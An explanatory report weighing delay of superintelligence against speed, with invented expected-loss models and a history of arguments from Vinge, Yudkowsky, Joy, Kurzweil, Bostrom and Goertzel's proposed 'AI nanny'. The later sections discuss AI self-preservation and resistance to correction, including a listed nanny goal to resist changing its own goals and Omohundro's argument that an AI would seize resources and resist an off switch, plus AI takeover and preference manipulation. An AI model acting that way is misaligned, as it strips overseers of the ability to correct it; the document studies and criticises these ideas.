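# Slowing the Singularity: Whether Delay Is a Reasonable Policy, and How the Answer Depends on Who Launches

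## The choice between speed and delay, and why the launcher matters

The technological singularity is the point at which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself, or speeds up science, so fast that humans can no longer predict or control what happens. Most of the debate concerns the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Such a system might cure most diseases, but it might also escape human control and kill everyone. People who take both possibilities seriously disagree about timing. Some want to delay superintelligence until researchers can make it safe. Others think that reaching it sooner gives people a better chance of survival, because people die during the wait and because a delay may let a military, an autocrat or a small group seeking power get there first.

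The question is practical because AI companies are automating their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it already has a "research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better successors with little or no human involvement) had not arrived but could come before most institutions are ready. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has since warned in a stock-market filing that its future models may soon cross its internal threshold for sharply accelerated progress, though it has identified no current model as having crossed it.

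METR, an outside non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as in previous years, and that the use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so the cause of the speed-up is less well documented than the speed-up itself.

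The launch is the step at which someone puts superintelligence to large-scale use. Real deployment would probably be gradual and spread over many actors, but treating it as a single event makes the trade-offs easier to see. The launcher is whoever controls that step, whether a company, a state, a coalition or a small group. In this report, "power-dominated" describes a launch in which the people in control want dominance over others, or in which the contest that put them there selected for people who do. Examples would be a launch by a general who takes over a national AI programme or by a faction that wins a struggle inside a company.

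Delay comes in two forms. A pause stops some or all frontier development (work on the most capable models) for a stated period or an open-ended one. Pacing slows that work without stopping it. Scientific American reported that Anthropic wants the world to have the option "to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The same decision can be a pause for particular models and pacing for the company as a whole, as when OpenAI halted one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while other research continued.

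The choice between pausing development and pacing it can affect who launches. By the time a pause ends, enough chips and algorithms may have accumulated to allow a sudden jump in capability. This build-up is known as an overhang, and whoever holds most of it is well placed to launch. Pacing creates less of an overhang but is probably harder to verify, since an inspector can recognise an idle data centre more easily than one running at half speed.

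### Transition risk and state risk

Transition risk, which some authors call step risk, is the one-off chance that the launch itself ends in catastrophe. For instance, the system might turn out to have goals its makers did not intend, when nobody can stop it any more. State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as a given condition lasts. Life before superintelligence is one such condition, with continuing risks from ageing, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Even a small state risk becomes substantial over time, since an annual 0.1% chance of catastrophe adds up to nearly 10% over a century.

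The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to one facing a patient with severe heart disease, who can undergo a risky operation or leave the disease untreated. The operation represents the transition risk, and the disease represents the state risk. To use invented figures, suppose that surgery today kills 20 patients in 100, that a better technique due in six months will kill only 10, and that the disease kills 1 in 100 each month. A patient who waits has a 94% chance of living to have the operation and then a 90% chance of surviving it. That is about 85% overall, against 80% for surgery today, so waiting is better. But if the disease kills 3 in 100 each month, the chance of reaching the operation drops to 83% and the overall chance to 75%, and immediate surgery is better. The decision therefore depends on how fast the operation is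 getting safer and how fast the disease kills, as well as on how dangerous the operation is now.

Both rates are hard to estimate for AI. The first depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable measure of it. The second may rise during the wait. Bostrom points out that AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a war.

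People who agree on every fact about AI could also want quite different launch dates because they disagree morally about what belongs in the state risk. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, a little under 1% of everyone alive. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, each year of waiting is a heavy loss, at least if superintelligence could have prevented most of those deaths. An impersonal view counts all future people, including those who may never be born. On that view a year's deaths are still a tragedy, but they matter little compared with the whole of the future, and the main state risk is a disaster from which humanity never recovers.

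### Three effects of a year's delay

The surgery comparison omits the possibility that delay changes who launches. A patient who postpones an operation can usually count on a surgeon at least as good as today's, but a society that postpones superintelligence has no such assurance, because a different launcher may go first without its consent. Bostrom acknowledges that who launches may be correlated with when, but he places the matter outside the scope of his paper.

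Once the launcher can change, a year's delay has three effects. Safety research lowers the transition risk. Everyone lives through another year of state risk. And the odds on who launches shift, in one direction or the other. In symbols, delay reduces the expected loss when

S > W + ΔQ × G

where S is the safety gained, W is the loss from waiting, ΔQ is the change in the probability of a power-dominated launch, and G is the gap between the expected loss from such a launch and the expected loss from a careful one. ΔQ can be negative, and then the last term counts in favour of delay. The rule assumes that a year of safety research helps every launcher equally, which is generous to a group that might ignore the research.

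The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Each loss is an expected share of the future's value, so a 30% loss could mean a 30% chance of losing everything or a certain loss of 30% of that value.

A careful developer could launch now, at an expected loss of 30%. After another year of safety research its figure would be 27%. But during that year there is a 5% chance that a power-seeking group launches instead, at an expected loss of 87%. (A number that high could come from a one-in-two chance that the group loses control of its system and everything is lost, and a one-in-two chance that it keeps control and rules badly enough, for long enough, to destroy 74% of the value.) The expected loss after the delay is

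0.95 × 27 + 0.05 × 87 = 30

so delay gains nothing. The research was worth 3 points. The 5% chance of a launcher who is 60 points worse costs 3 points as well. And this leaves W at zero, so any loss from the year of waiting would make delay the worse choice.

Delay could instead make a power-seeking launcher less likely. If today's race already carries a 20% chance of such a launcher, with an expected loss of 90%, and the expected loss with a careful developer is still 30%, the overall expected loss from launching now is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42%. If a year's delay under an agreement cuts the chance of a power-seeking launcher to 15%, and safety research lowers the two losses to 27% and 87%, the overall expected loss becomes 0.85 × 27 + 0.15 × 87 = 36%. Delay therefore reduces the expected loss by 6 percentage points, half from the research and half from the lower chance of a power-seeking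 launcher.

The table shows these cases and one more, in which the race starts out just as dangerous but the year's delay makes a power-seeking launcher more likely.

| Invented scenario | Chance of a power-seeking launcher | Loss if careful | Loss if power-seeking | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer launches now | 0% | 30% | – | 30% |
| One year later, a rival may step in | 5% | 27% | 87% | 30% |
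| Launch now, in a race | 20% | 30% | 90% | 42% |
| One year later, under an agreement that works | 15% | 27% | 87% | 36% |
| One year later, under an agreement that backfires | 25% | 27% | 87% | 42% |

In the last row, a rise of 5 percentage points in the chance of a power-seeking launcher cancels the benefit of the year's safety research, whether that chance started at zero or at 20%. An advocate of delay who shows that the present race is reckless has therefore shown that the expected loss is high, but still has to argue that waiting a year would reduce it. An advocate of speed gains just as little by pointing out that a delayed launch could fall into the wrong hands, since an immediate one could too.

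The gap between the launchers matters as much as the shift in their odds. If the gap is 60 points, a shift of 5 percentage points wipes out 3 points of safety, but if the gap is only 20 points, it takes a shift of 15. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Bostrom describes as regarding the advent of superintelligence as almost certain doom, would presumably put the gap close to zero, since a system that kills everyone does so whoever switches it on. For them, safety matters far more than who launches. Someone who expects the technical problem to be mostly solved by launch day will attribute most of the remaining loss to what people do with the technology, and may think the choice of launcher matters more than another year of research.

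OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. If that is true of every company that might be the careful developer, the careful developer's expected loss should be set higher than an unworried outsider would guess, and closer to the power-seeking group's. The gap between the two also depends partly on the moral view. A tyranny that cured ageing would still save its subjects' lives, which counts for a good deal on a person-affecting view, but an impersonal view also has to count everyone born under the tyranny afterwards.

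### Which way delay moves the launcher

A company that waits alone can do so safely only while it stays ahead of its nearest rival. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months and finds it unclear who is ahead. If a careful developer with a three-month lead waits for twelve months, its rivals have nine months in which one of them could launch. Waiting safely for the full year in the illustration therefore requires an agreement or a law that binds the rivals too.

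Bostrom lists several ways a halt to AI development could put the work in worse hands. A halt binds only the developers who obey it, so the work may go underground or move to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. If a government exempts national security from its own moratorium, AI development shifts from the civilian sector to the military, where there is less democratic oversight and more danger of an AI-assisted coup. Parties to a treaty may cheat through covert programmes. Strict enforcement would prevent some of these outcomes, but it requires a strong control apparatus, which could itself push the future in a totalitarian direction. Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these possibilities, so his list shows that ΔQ could be positive but not how large it is.

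A race also favours laboratories that skip precautions. If one laboratory spends three months on testing, or on rules that prevent its own chief executive from commanding the system alone, it falls three months behind a laboratory that does neither. An agreement could remove that disadvantage. Bostrom accepts that closely matched American and Chinese projects might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres are idle. He also thinks an international ban with effective verification might avoid some of the militarisation and coup risk that a single government's moratorium would bring.

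A group could also become the launcher by stealing a finished model, without having a lead or training anything itself. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal by the time the AI doubles the pace of the company's research, and METR's estimate suggests that the company may be close to that point. Spending a few extra months on security then would lower the chance of a power-dominated launch, provided that a less careful rival did not overtake the company in that time.

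## Building AI first as protection against other technologies, 1993 to 2003

The argument that a ban on dangerous AI only changes who builds it predates OpenAI by two decades. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He did not think governments could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and he thought these advantages so compelling that a law against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected the work to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

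Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety measures. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. He did not conclude that anyone should hurry. He believed that people could still influence the conditions under which the singularity began, and he suggested more work on amplifying human intelligence, for example by having people and computers play chess as teams.

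Vinge also left open who "someone else" might be. The argument works best when some competitors think the risk is small, because a government gains nothing from being first to a machine it expects to kill its citizens. If every government were as frightened as Vinge imagined, they would have a reason to stop together.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now expects superintelligence to kill everyone, started out wanting it as soon as possible. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a notice to a mailing list for technological optimists called the Extropians, announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity", which offered a provisional meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

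The essay begins with a calculation quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005). Computing speed doubles every two years. If AI systems as capable as humans take over the research, and each doubling still takes them two years of work as they experience it, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point the calculated speed becomes infinite. Yudkowsky's estimates put the date at 2021, and he wrote that he would like to bring it about sooner.

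Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, argued that superintelligence had to be built quickly, before nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. He expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnology's military uses at full speed, keep the technology from everyone else and use it for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside those organisations tried to seize control. He thought this would probably kill most of the world's population, and perhaps all life in the Solar System, but that a superintelligence might be powerful enough to prevent it.

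Yudkowsky based the plan's timetable on estimates of when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others arrived to speed it up. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate. He therefore set a target of 2010, though he would have preferred 2005, for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and redesigns itself until it is far more intelligent. He thought uploading was too far behind to catch up. To begin the work he wanted about $100,000, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for three years.

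His method for choosing between plans resembles the rule S > W + ΔQ × G. He wrote that an action's importance depends on how much it shifts the probabilities of different futures and how much those futures differ in value. Although he could have used this method to compare a good launcher with a bad one, he treated any singularity as so much better than extinction that nobody "can afford to be picky, at all" about which kind it is. For example, he argued that even if minds that began as humans turned out to be nicer than minds that began as AI, sabotaging AI research in favour of uploading would be a mistake, because a fight between the two camps would make both outcomes less likely and nanotechnological war more likely.

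Yudkowsky also did not expect humans to remain in charge for long. The seed AI would improve itself until it could decide what to do next, so the character of the people who switched it on would hardly matter. He also paid little attention to whether they had the right to do so. He hoped that politicians would not interfere, and that supercomputer vendors would either believe in the project or ignore what it was doing when the time came to run the final program. If a country banned the research, the developers could move to Australia or, if necessary, China, with copies of their work stored offshore. They could also go underground and contribute encrypted code under concealed identities. If a legislature had banned AI in 2000, this project would have been a real example of Vinge's "someone else".

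The argument for hurrying depends on the nanotechnology deadline, for which the evidence was thin. Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, but the self-copying machines he feared have still not appeared. He also admitted that he found it hard to picture how the new technology would lead to a world war, and that he could find no account of the stages involved. A developer who rushed out a poorly understood AI to meet the 2010 deadline would have risked everyone's life to avoid a danger that did not arise.

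Even if nanotechnology had arrived on time, racing to build AI might have caused the war it was meant to prevent. One of the arguments Yudkowsky found convincing came from *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud in the Foresight Institute archive. Gubrud feared that rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to be the first to begin a full-scale military build-up. But he expected the same pressure from any arms production fully automated by advanced AI, as well as from nanotechnology. A country could automate arms production this way before it had a superintelligence able to keep the peace.

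More recent writers often treat the other technologies as consequences of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists nanotechnology alongside bioweapons and drone swarms among the dangers that rapid AI progress could bring. If AI makes nanotechnology possible, then building AI first protects people only if someone, or the AI itself, can control what the AI invents.

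### Joy and Kurzweil on giving up dangerous research

While Yudkowsky was planning to build AI before nanotechnology arrived, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted people to stop developing nanotechnology. In Wired (2000), he argued for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, an engineered organism or a tiny machine that reproduces can spread from a single accident. He thought that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and that humanity might not survive meeting them.

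Joy rejected defensive technology. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a shield could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself, and that shields against the other technologies would be at least as dangerous as the threats. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's plan, since a superintelligence built to stop nanotechnological war is also a shield, and probably the most powerful one imaginable.

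Joy's main example of successful relinquishment was biological weapons. The United States unilaterally stopped developing them because it realised that they would take enormous effort to create and that rogue nations or terrorists could then easily copy them. An international convention followed in 1972. The example is less encouraging than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret programme that violated it. The United States also gave up relatively little, since it kept its nuclear weapons. Giving up AI would mean giving up far more, and Joy recognised that companies were developing his three technologies for profit. He therefore thought verification would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, less commercial secrecy and scientists brave enough to expose violations by their own employers.

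Joy also described a project that continued after the fear of a worse launcher no longer justified it. Robert Oppenheimer led the effort to build the atomic bomb partly because Hitler might get one. After Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing so that the new United Nations would know about atomic weapons. Joy suspected that the real reason was momentum, because the first test was close. The original fear may have been justified, but the episode suggests that people who start a race to beat a particular rival should decide in advance what they will do if the rival drops out.

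In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) accepted most of Joy's warnings but rejected his remedy. He argued that abandoning a broad field such as nanotechnology would push it underground, where work would continue without ethics or regulation and "less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. Vinge had not said who might launch instead, and Kurzweil gave an example, though he was writing mainly about pathogens and nanotechnology. He added that waiting would harm people with cancer and other diseases that the same research might cure.

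Kurzweil's other reason for thinking relinquishment impossible is hard to reconcile with this one. He argued that nobody can remove nanotechnology from the economy, because it results from a trend towards smaller components across all of technology, and because modern fields depend on one another. Advanced medicine, for example, needs chemistry, physics, computing and a rich society to pay for the equipment. But if fields are this interdependent, a terrorist group cut off from universities and suppliers should find it very hard to continue the work. A ban might then slow underground developers almost as much as legal ones, depending on what they needed. A pathogen that one person can make in an ordinary laboratory is hard to ban, but a project that requires thousands of specialists and a huge factory is much easier to find.

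Kurzweil did support "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which scientists give up particular designs but continue working in the field. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another safeguard would make such machines get their copying instructions from a central server, so that an escaped machine could not copy itself.

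Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he put at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. But defenders against viruses had been able to learn from thousands of attacks that killed nobody. Kurzweil anticipated this objection and argued that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. A more intense response is little help, however, if the first failure leaves no chance to try again.

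### Bostrom on the order of inventions

Bostrom took a position between Joy's and Yudkowsky's. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he proposed "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrived. For example, he wanted vaccines and sensors to arrive before biological weapons spread, and defences against nanotechnology to arrive before many countries had nanotechnology weapons.

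Bostrom applied this idea to AI in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive its dangers and then the arrival of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help them deal with nanotechnology, so they face one great danger instead of two. He concluded that the overall risk was probably lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible but with great care.

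Speed and care can conflict, and a short calculation shows when. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if it arrives first, *a* the chance that a carefully built superintelligence does so, and *r* the chance that a rushed one does. Assume that a superintelligence which turns out well removes the nanotechnology danger completely. Rushing is then the safer choice when

1 − *r* > (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*)

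If *n* is 20% and *a* is 30%, both invented values, the chance of surviving both technologies when nanotechnology comes first is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. Rushing is then better if a rushed superintelligence has less than a 44% chance of killing everyone. If *n* is only 2%, the chance of surviving both rises to about 69%, and rushing is better only if it adds less than 1.4 percentage points to the 30% risk. The case for building AI first therefore depends on the other technology being very dangerous and on rushing adding little risk.

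Bostrom warned that a well-meaning team might make a mistake in the system's goals, and create, for example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the Earth into paperclip factories. He also warned that its makers might deliberately build it to serve a select group instead of humanity as a whole. This second case is close to a power-dominated launch, although he did not work out whether waiting would make one more or less likely.

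### The cost of delay in "Astronomical Waste"

In another 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asked how much value is lost while humanity waits for advanced technology. He assumed that people could eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If it has about 10¹³ stars and each can support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10²³ possible lives, or in Bostrom's round figure a hundred trillion every second. He also considered minds running on computers powered by the stars. If each star can power 10⁴² operations a second and each human mind needs 10¹⁷, the loss is 10³⁸ lives a century.

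Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though these figures appear to make an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would lose. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is about what people gain by reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Bostrom therefore valued such a reduction at more than ten million years of delay.

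This result depends on an impersonal, utilitarian view that gives a life in the distant future the same weight as one today. On a person-affecting view, the trade would be terrible, since everyone alive today would die long before the ten million years ended. The calculation also assumes that settling the galaxies is possible and that the value of the future is roughly proportional to how long it lasts. Someone who thinks large-scale settlement will never happen has much less reason to accept such a long delay for such a small gain in safety.

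Even on Bostrom's assumptions, waiting is worthwhile only if it makes people safer overall. A year's delay loses about a billionth of the future. But if other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the expected loss from that risk is a million times larger. Safety research would then have to reduce the risk of extinction from the launch by more than 0.1 percentage points for each year of delay.

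Delay can do just as much harm by changing who launches superintelligence. If waiting adds one percentage point to the chance of a permanent tyranny that would destroy most of the future's value, the expected loss is comparable to millions of years of delay. A small shift towards a worse launcher therefore matters far more than a decade of lost time. For the same reason, Bostrom could recommend early superintelligence and defend enormous delays in the same year. He wanted whatever gave humanity the best chance of survival, and he thought that facing nanotechnology without a superintelligence would reduce that chance.

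### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky abandoned his original argument when he stopped assuming that a superintelligence would be good by default. In a series of essays in 2008, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he explained that he had once believed that if some goals were objectively right, a mind much smarter than ours would discover them and act on them. Building such a mind quickly therefore seemed moral, even for someone who had no idea what the right goals were. In 2000 he began to consider what would happen if that belief was wrong.

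Yudkowsky came to see that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not determine which goals a system has. A superintelligence could therefore understand human morality perfectly and still have no reason to follow it. The Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) treated benevolence as something developers had to design. Over the next few years, Yudkowsky became convinced that this was far harder than he had thought and that a well-intentioned team could kill everyone by mistake.

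Yudkowsky did not need to change his mind about nanotechnology or war to reverse his conclusion about timing. He originally assumed that a rushed superintelligence had no chance of destroying humanity, which made building AI before nanotechnology safer however small the danger from nanotechnology. If the chance is above 90%, as he later came to believe, even a very dangerous world without superintelligence is safer than a rushed launch.

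In 2013 he applied this reasoning to economic growth in an essay called *Do Earths with Slower Economic Growth Have a Better Chance at FAI?* ("FAI" stands for friendly AI). He suspected that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many teams, and benefits more from cheap computing power, than work on safe AI, which may depend on a few people having a series of difficult ideas. If so, faster growth would speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI, because hiring more programmers helps less when each idea depends on the one before. He did not recommend damaging the economy, which he thought would be risky and ineffective, but he doubted that someone worried about AI should be eager to speed up growth.

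The essay was tentative, and there are good reasons to doubt its conclusion. Growth also pays for safety research, and rising living standards may make international cooperation easier. A stagnant world would spend longer exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. It might also become more hostile, and so more likely to put AI projects under military control.

If a single careful company pauses, its rivals have time to overtake it. Slower economic growth avoids this problem if it happens everywhere, because every developer then has less money and computing power, and the leader may keep its lead. But a slump confined to democracies would shift the lead towards autocracies. By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted a much more direct approach, and he called in TIME for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development.

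## A caretaker AI to hold back the singularity

Vinge thought that governments could not stop the development of superhuman machines. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested using an AI instead. It would have "mildly superhuman" intelligence and powers of surveillance, and would either prevent the singularity permanently or delay it until people understood how to make it go well.

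He had set out the system's properties a year earlier. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagined an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, and it would control a huge number of robots, as well as robot factories and self-driving cars. It would choose whichever actions best served an explicit set of goals, including these seven:

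- It should strongly resist changing its own goals.
- It should strongly resist any rapid change in its own intelligence.
- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and material scarcity.
- It must stop anyone developing technology that would threaten its ability to do its job.
- It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
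- It must stay open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves once the children have grown up. But this nanny would hand control to another AI, and humans would regain it only if that AI gave it to them. The 200-year term was arbitrary. If researchers learned how to launch a friendly superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which Goertzel thought tolerable because nobody would be dying in the meantime. His delay is unusual because abolishing involuntary death would remove most of the harm of waiting, even on a person-affecting view.

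### Why Goertzel preferred it to a race or a ban

Goertzel found the idea of a caretaker AI odious but defended it as better than the alternatives. Yudkowsky wanted to build a friendly superintelligence first, but Goertzel thought this would take astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. Human-level AI, nanotechnology and synthetic organisms seemed to him to need only moderate breakthroughs, so these dangerous technologies would probably arrive sooner.

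Goertzel did not think Joy's relinquishment would work either. If the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he expected China and Russia to see an opportunity and carry on. Kurzweil's fine-grained version would need someone to enforce it, and he thought government agencies were too slow. Enforcement would also get harder, because each advance lets people do more damage with less money and education. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists, first using the technology of 2011 and then using the technology of a couple of decades later.

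The full argument has four factual premises: nobody can practicably halt technological progress, progress gives small groups more destructive power, humans are becoming less able to monitor it, and a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good singularity. Goertzel added the value judgement that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable, though many people would consider 200 years very long.

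### Whether a safe caretaker is any easier to build

The proposal depends on a safe nanny AI being easier to build than a friendly AI, which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted. Their *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) reviewed the evidence that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, they also suggested that programming a safe nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a friendly AI. If so, the nanny cannot give developers time to solve those problems, because they need the solutions to build it.

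Goertzel's goal of avoiding actions that most people would oppose illustrates the difficulty, because the nanny has to predict what billions of people would think of a plan if they understood it. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, warn that a machine told to satisfy human preferences might alter people's brains so that they want things that are easy to provide. A nanny could get around its restriction in the same way, by making people less inclined to object.

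Goertzel replied that the nanny avoids the hardest problem, which is keeping an AI's goals intact while it redesigns itself into something vastly more intelligent. This answers part of the objection well, since a system that hardly changes itself does not need goals that survive radical change. But its developers still have to specify the goals correctly and be able to fix mistakes. Goertzel conceded that he had no perfect solution. He relied on instructing the nanny to be open-minded about its goals, and accepted that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the nanny took over, when nobody could undo the mistake.

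Goertzel was more confident that the nanny would not seek power for itself. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI would try to acquire resources and protect itself. Goertzel thought this applied only to an AI competing with others of similar strength, and the nanny would have no such competitors. But the argument as Sotala and Yampolskiy present it does not depend on competition. Extra resources are useful for nearly any goal, and a system that survives is more likely to achieve its goal. A nanny with slightly wrong goals would therefore have a reason to resist correction. Its instructions might even tell it to resist, since an off switch is a technology that threatens its ability to do its job.

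Goertzel also assumed an AI whose goals are written explicitly by programmers. He acknowledged that turning an AI into a nanny could be harder if its designers only weakly understood its internal workings, as they might with a close copy of the human brain. Today's leading systems are closer to that harder case, because they are neural networks that acquire their behaviour through training and their developers understand their internal workings poorly.

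The caretaker does not have to be perfectly safe to be worth building. Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, and that research during the delay would cut this to 5%. (Both numbers are invented.) People who build the caretaker first have to survive two launches. If *c* is the chance that the caretaker itself causes a catastrophe, building it is safer when

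(1 − *c*) × 0.95 > 0.70

which means that *c* must be below about 26%. If the research cuts the later risk only to 15%, *c* must be below about 18%. And if Muehlhauser and Salamon are right to the fullest extent, so that the caretaker is as dangerous as the superintelligence it postpones, building it first cannot improve the odds however much the research achieves.

How much the research achieves may also depend on the caretaker. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Link Ben Goertzel Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny* pointed out that the more intelligent successor is itself a threatening technology, and the caretaker has a duty to block such technologies. Yet someone has to research the successor and build prototypes before the handover. Allowing those experiments would create some of the danger the caretaker exists to prevent, but without them, two centuries of purely theoretical work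 might reduce the risk much less than the length of the delay suggests.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a nanny AI would probably be obsolete by the time it was finished. Even if it is easier to build than a friendly superintelligence, it is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so someone else will probably have built an ordinary AI one level more capable by then. The nanny's makers would therefore have to outpace every competitor before they could hold anyone back. Chalmers thought that a worldwide project with far greater resources than any competitor might manage this, but he doubted that countries could co-ordinate so well. A single breakaway group could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. Goertzel expected the nanny to spot a rival under construction as easily as a person supervising a room full of chimpanzees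 would, but it could do so only once it was running.

### Who would control the caretaker

Switching on the caretaker is already a launch, and it could be a power-dominated one even if it prevents another such launch a century from now. It puts an AI well above the human level in charge of the world's cameras and robots, and anyone who can give that AI orders has the kind of power that makes people worry about a bad launcher. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that such systems might give the groups that control them overwhelming military, economic or political power.

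Goertzel saw two conceivable ways to install the caretaker AI. One party could do so without asking permission, or the most powerful governments could do so by co-operating more closely than they do today. He expected co-operation to become easier once leaders understood the danger. Only co-operation between governments offers any protection against a launcher who wants dominance.

He also considered that the developers might secretly program the nanny to obey only them. His first answer was that they would be afraid to, because others who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password. That might deter a few programmers, but it would hardly deter an army, or anyone whose override already worked and who could use the world's robots for protection. His other answer was to develop the nanny through an open, international and democratic process. This is more convincing,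 since many independent inspectors are more likely to find a hidden override. But publishing the design would also help the competitors Chalmers worried about.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The same difficulty arises with other technologies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Banning the research would not have worked for long, because other scientists would have rediscovered the method. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting global economic output by more than half for over a decade. He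 considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom argues that protection against every technology of this kind would require two things. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop any individual or small group from preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, whose cameras and microphones stream to computers where an AI flags suspicious behaviour. An officer then watches the recording and decides whether to send a drone or the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

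The second is global governance strong enough to bind states. One country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, could expose every other country to a pandemic. States can also be the source of the danger, and one of Bostrom's examples is a race to build superintelligence. He notes that a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would satisfy the hypothesis. That should alarm anyone who wants delay in order to keep superintelligence away from a dominant power.

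Bostrom warns that surveillance could help a despotic regime protect itself from rebellion, and that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", dangerous whether or not its builders meant to use it. Goertzel's nanny would also provide an AI police force and robot workers. Bostrom mentions that a ruler with both would no longer depend on the people who restrain rulers today, though such a ruler might also have less reason to harm them.

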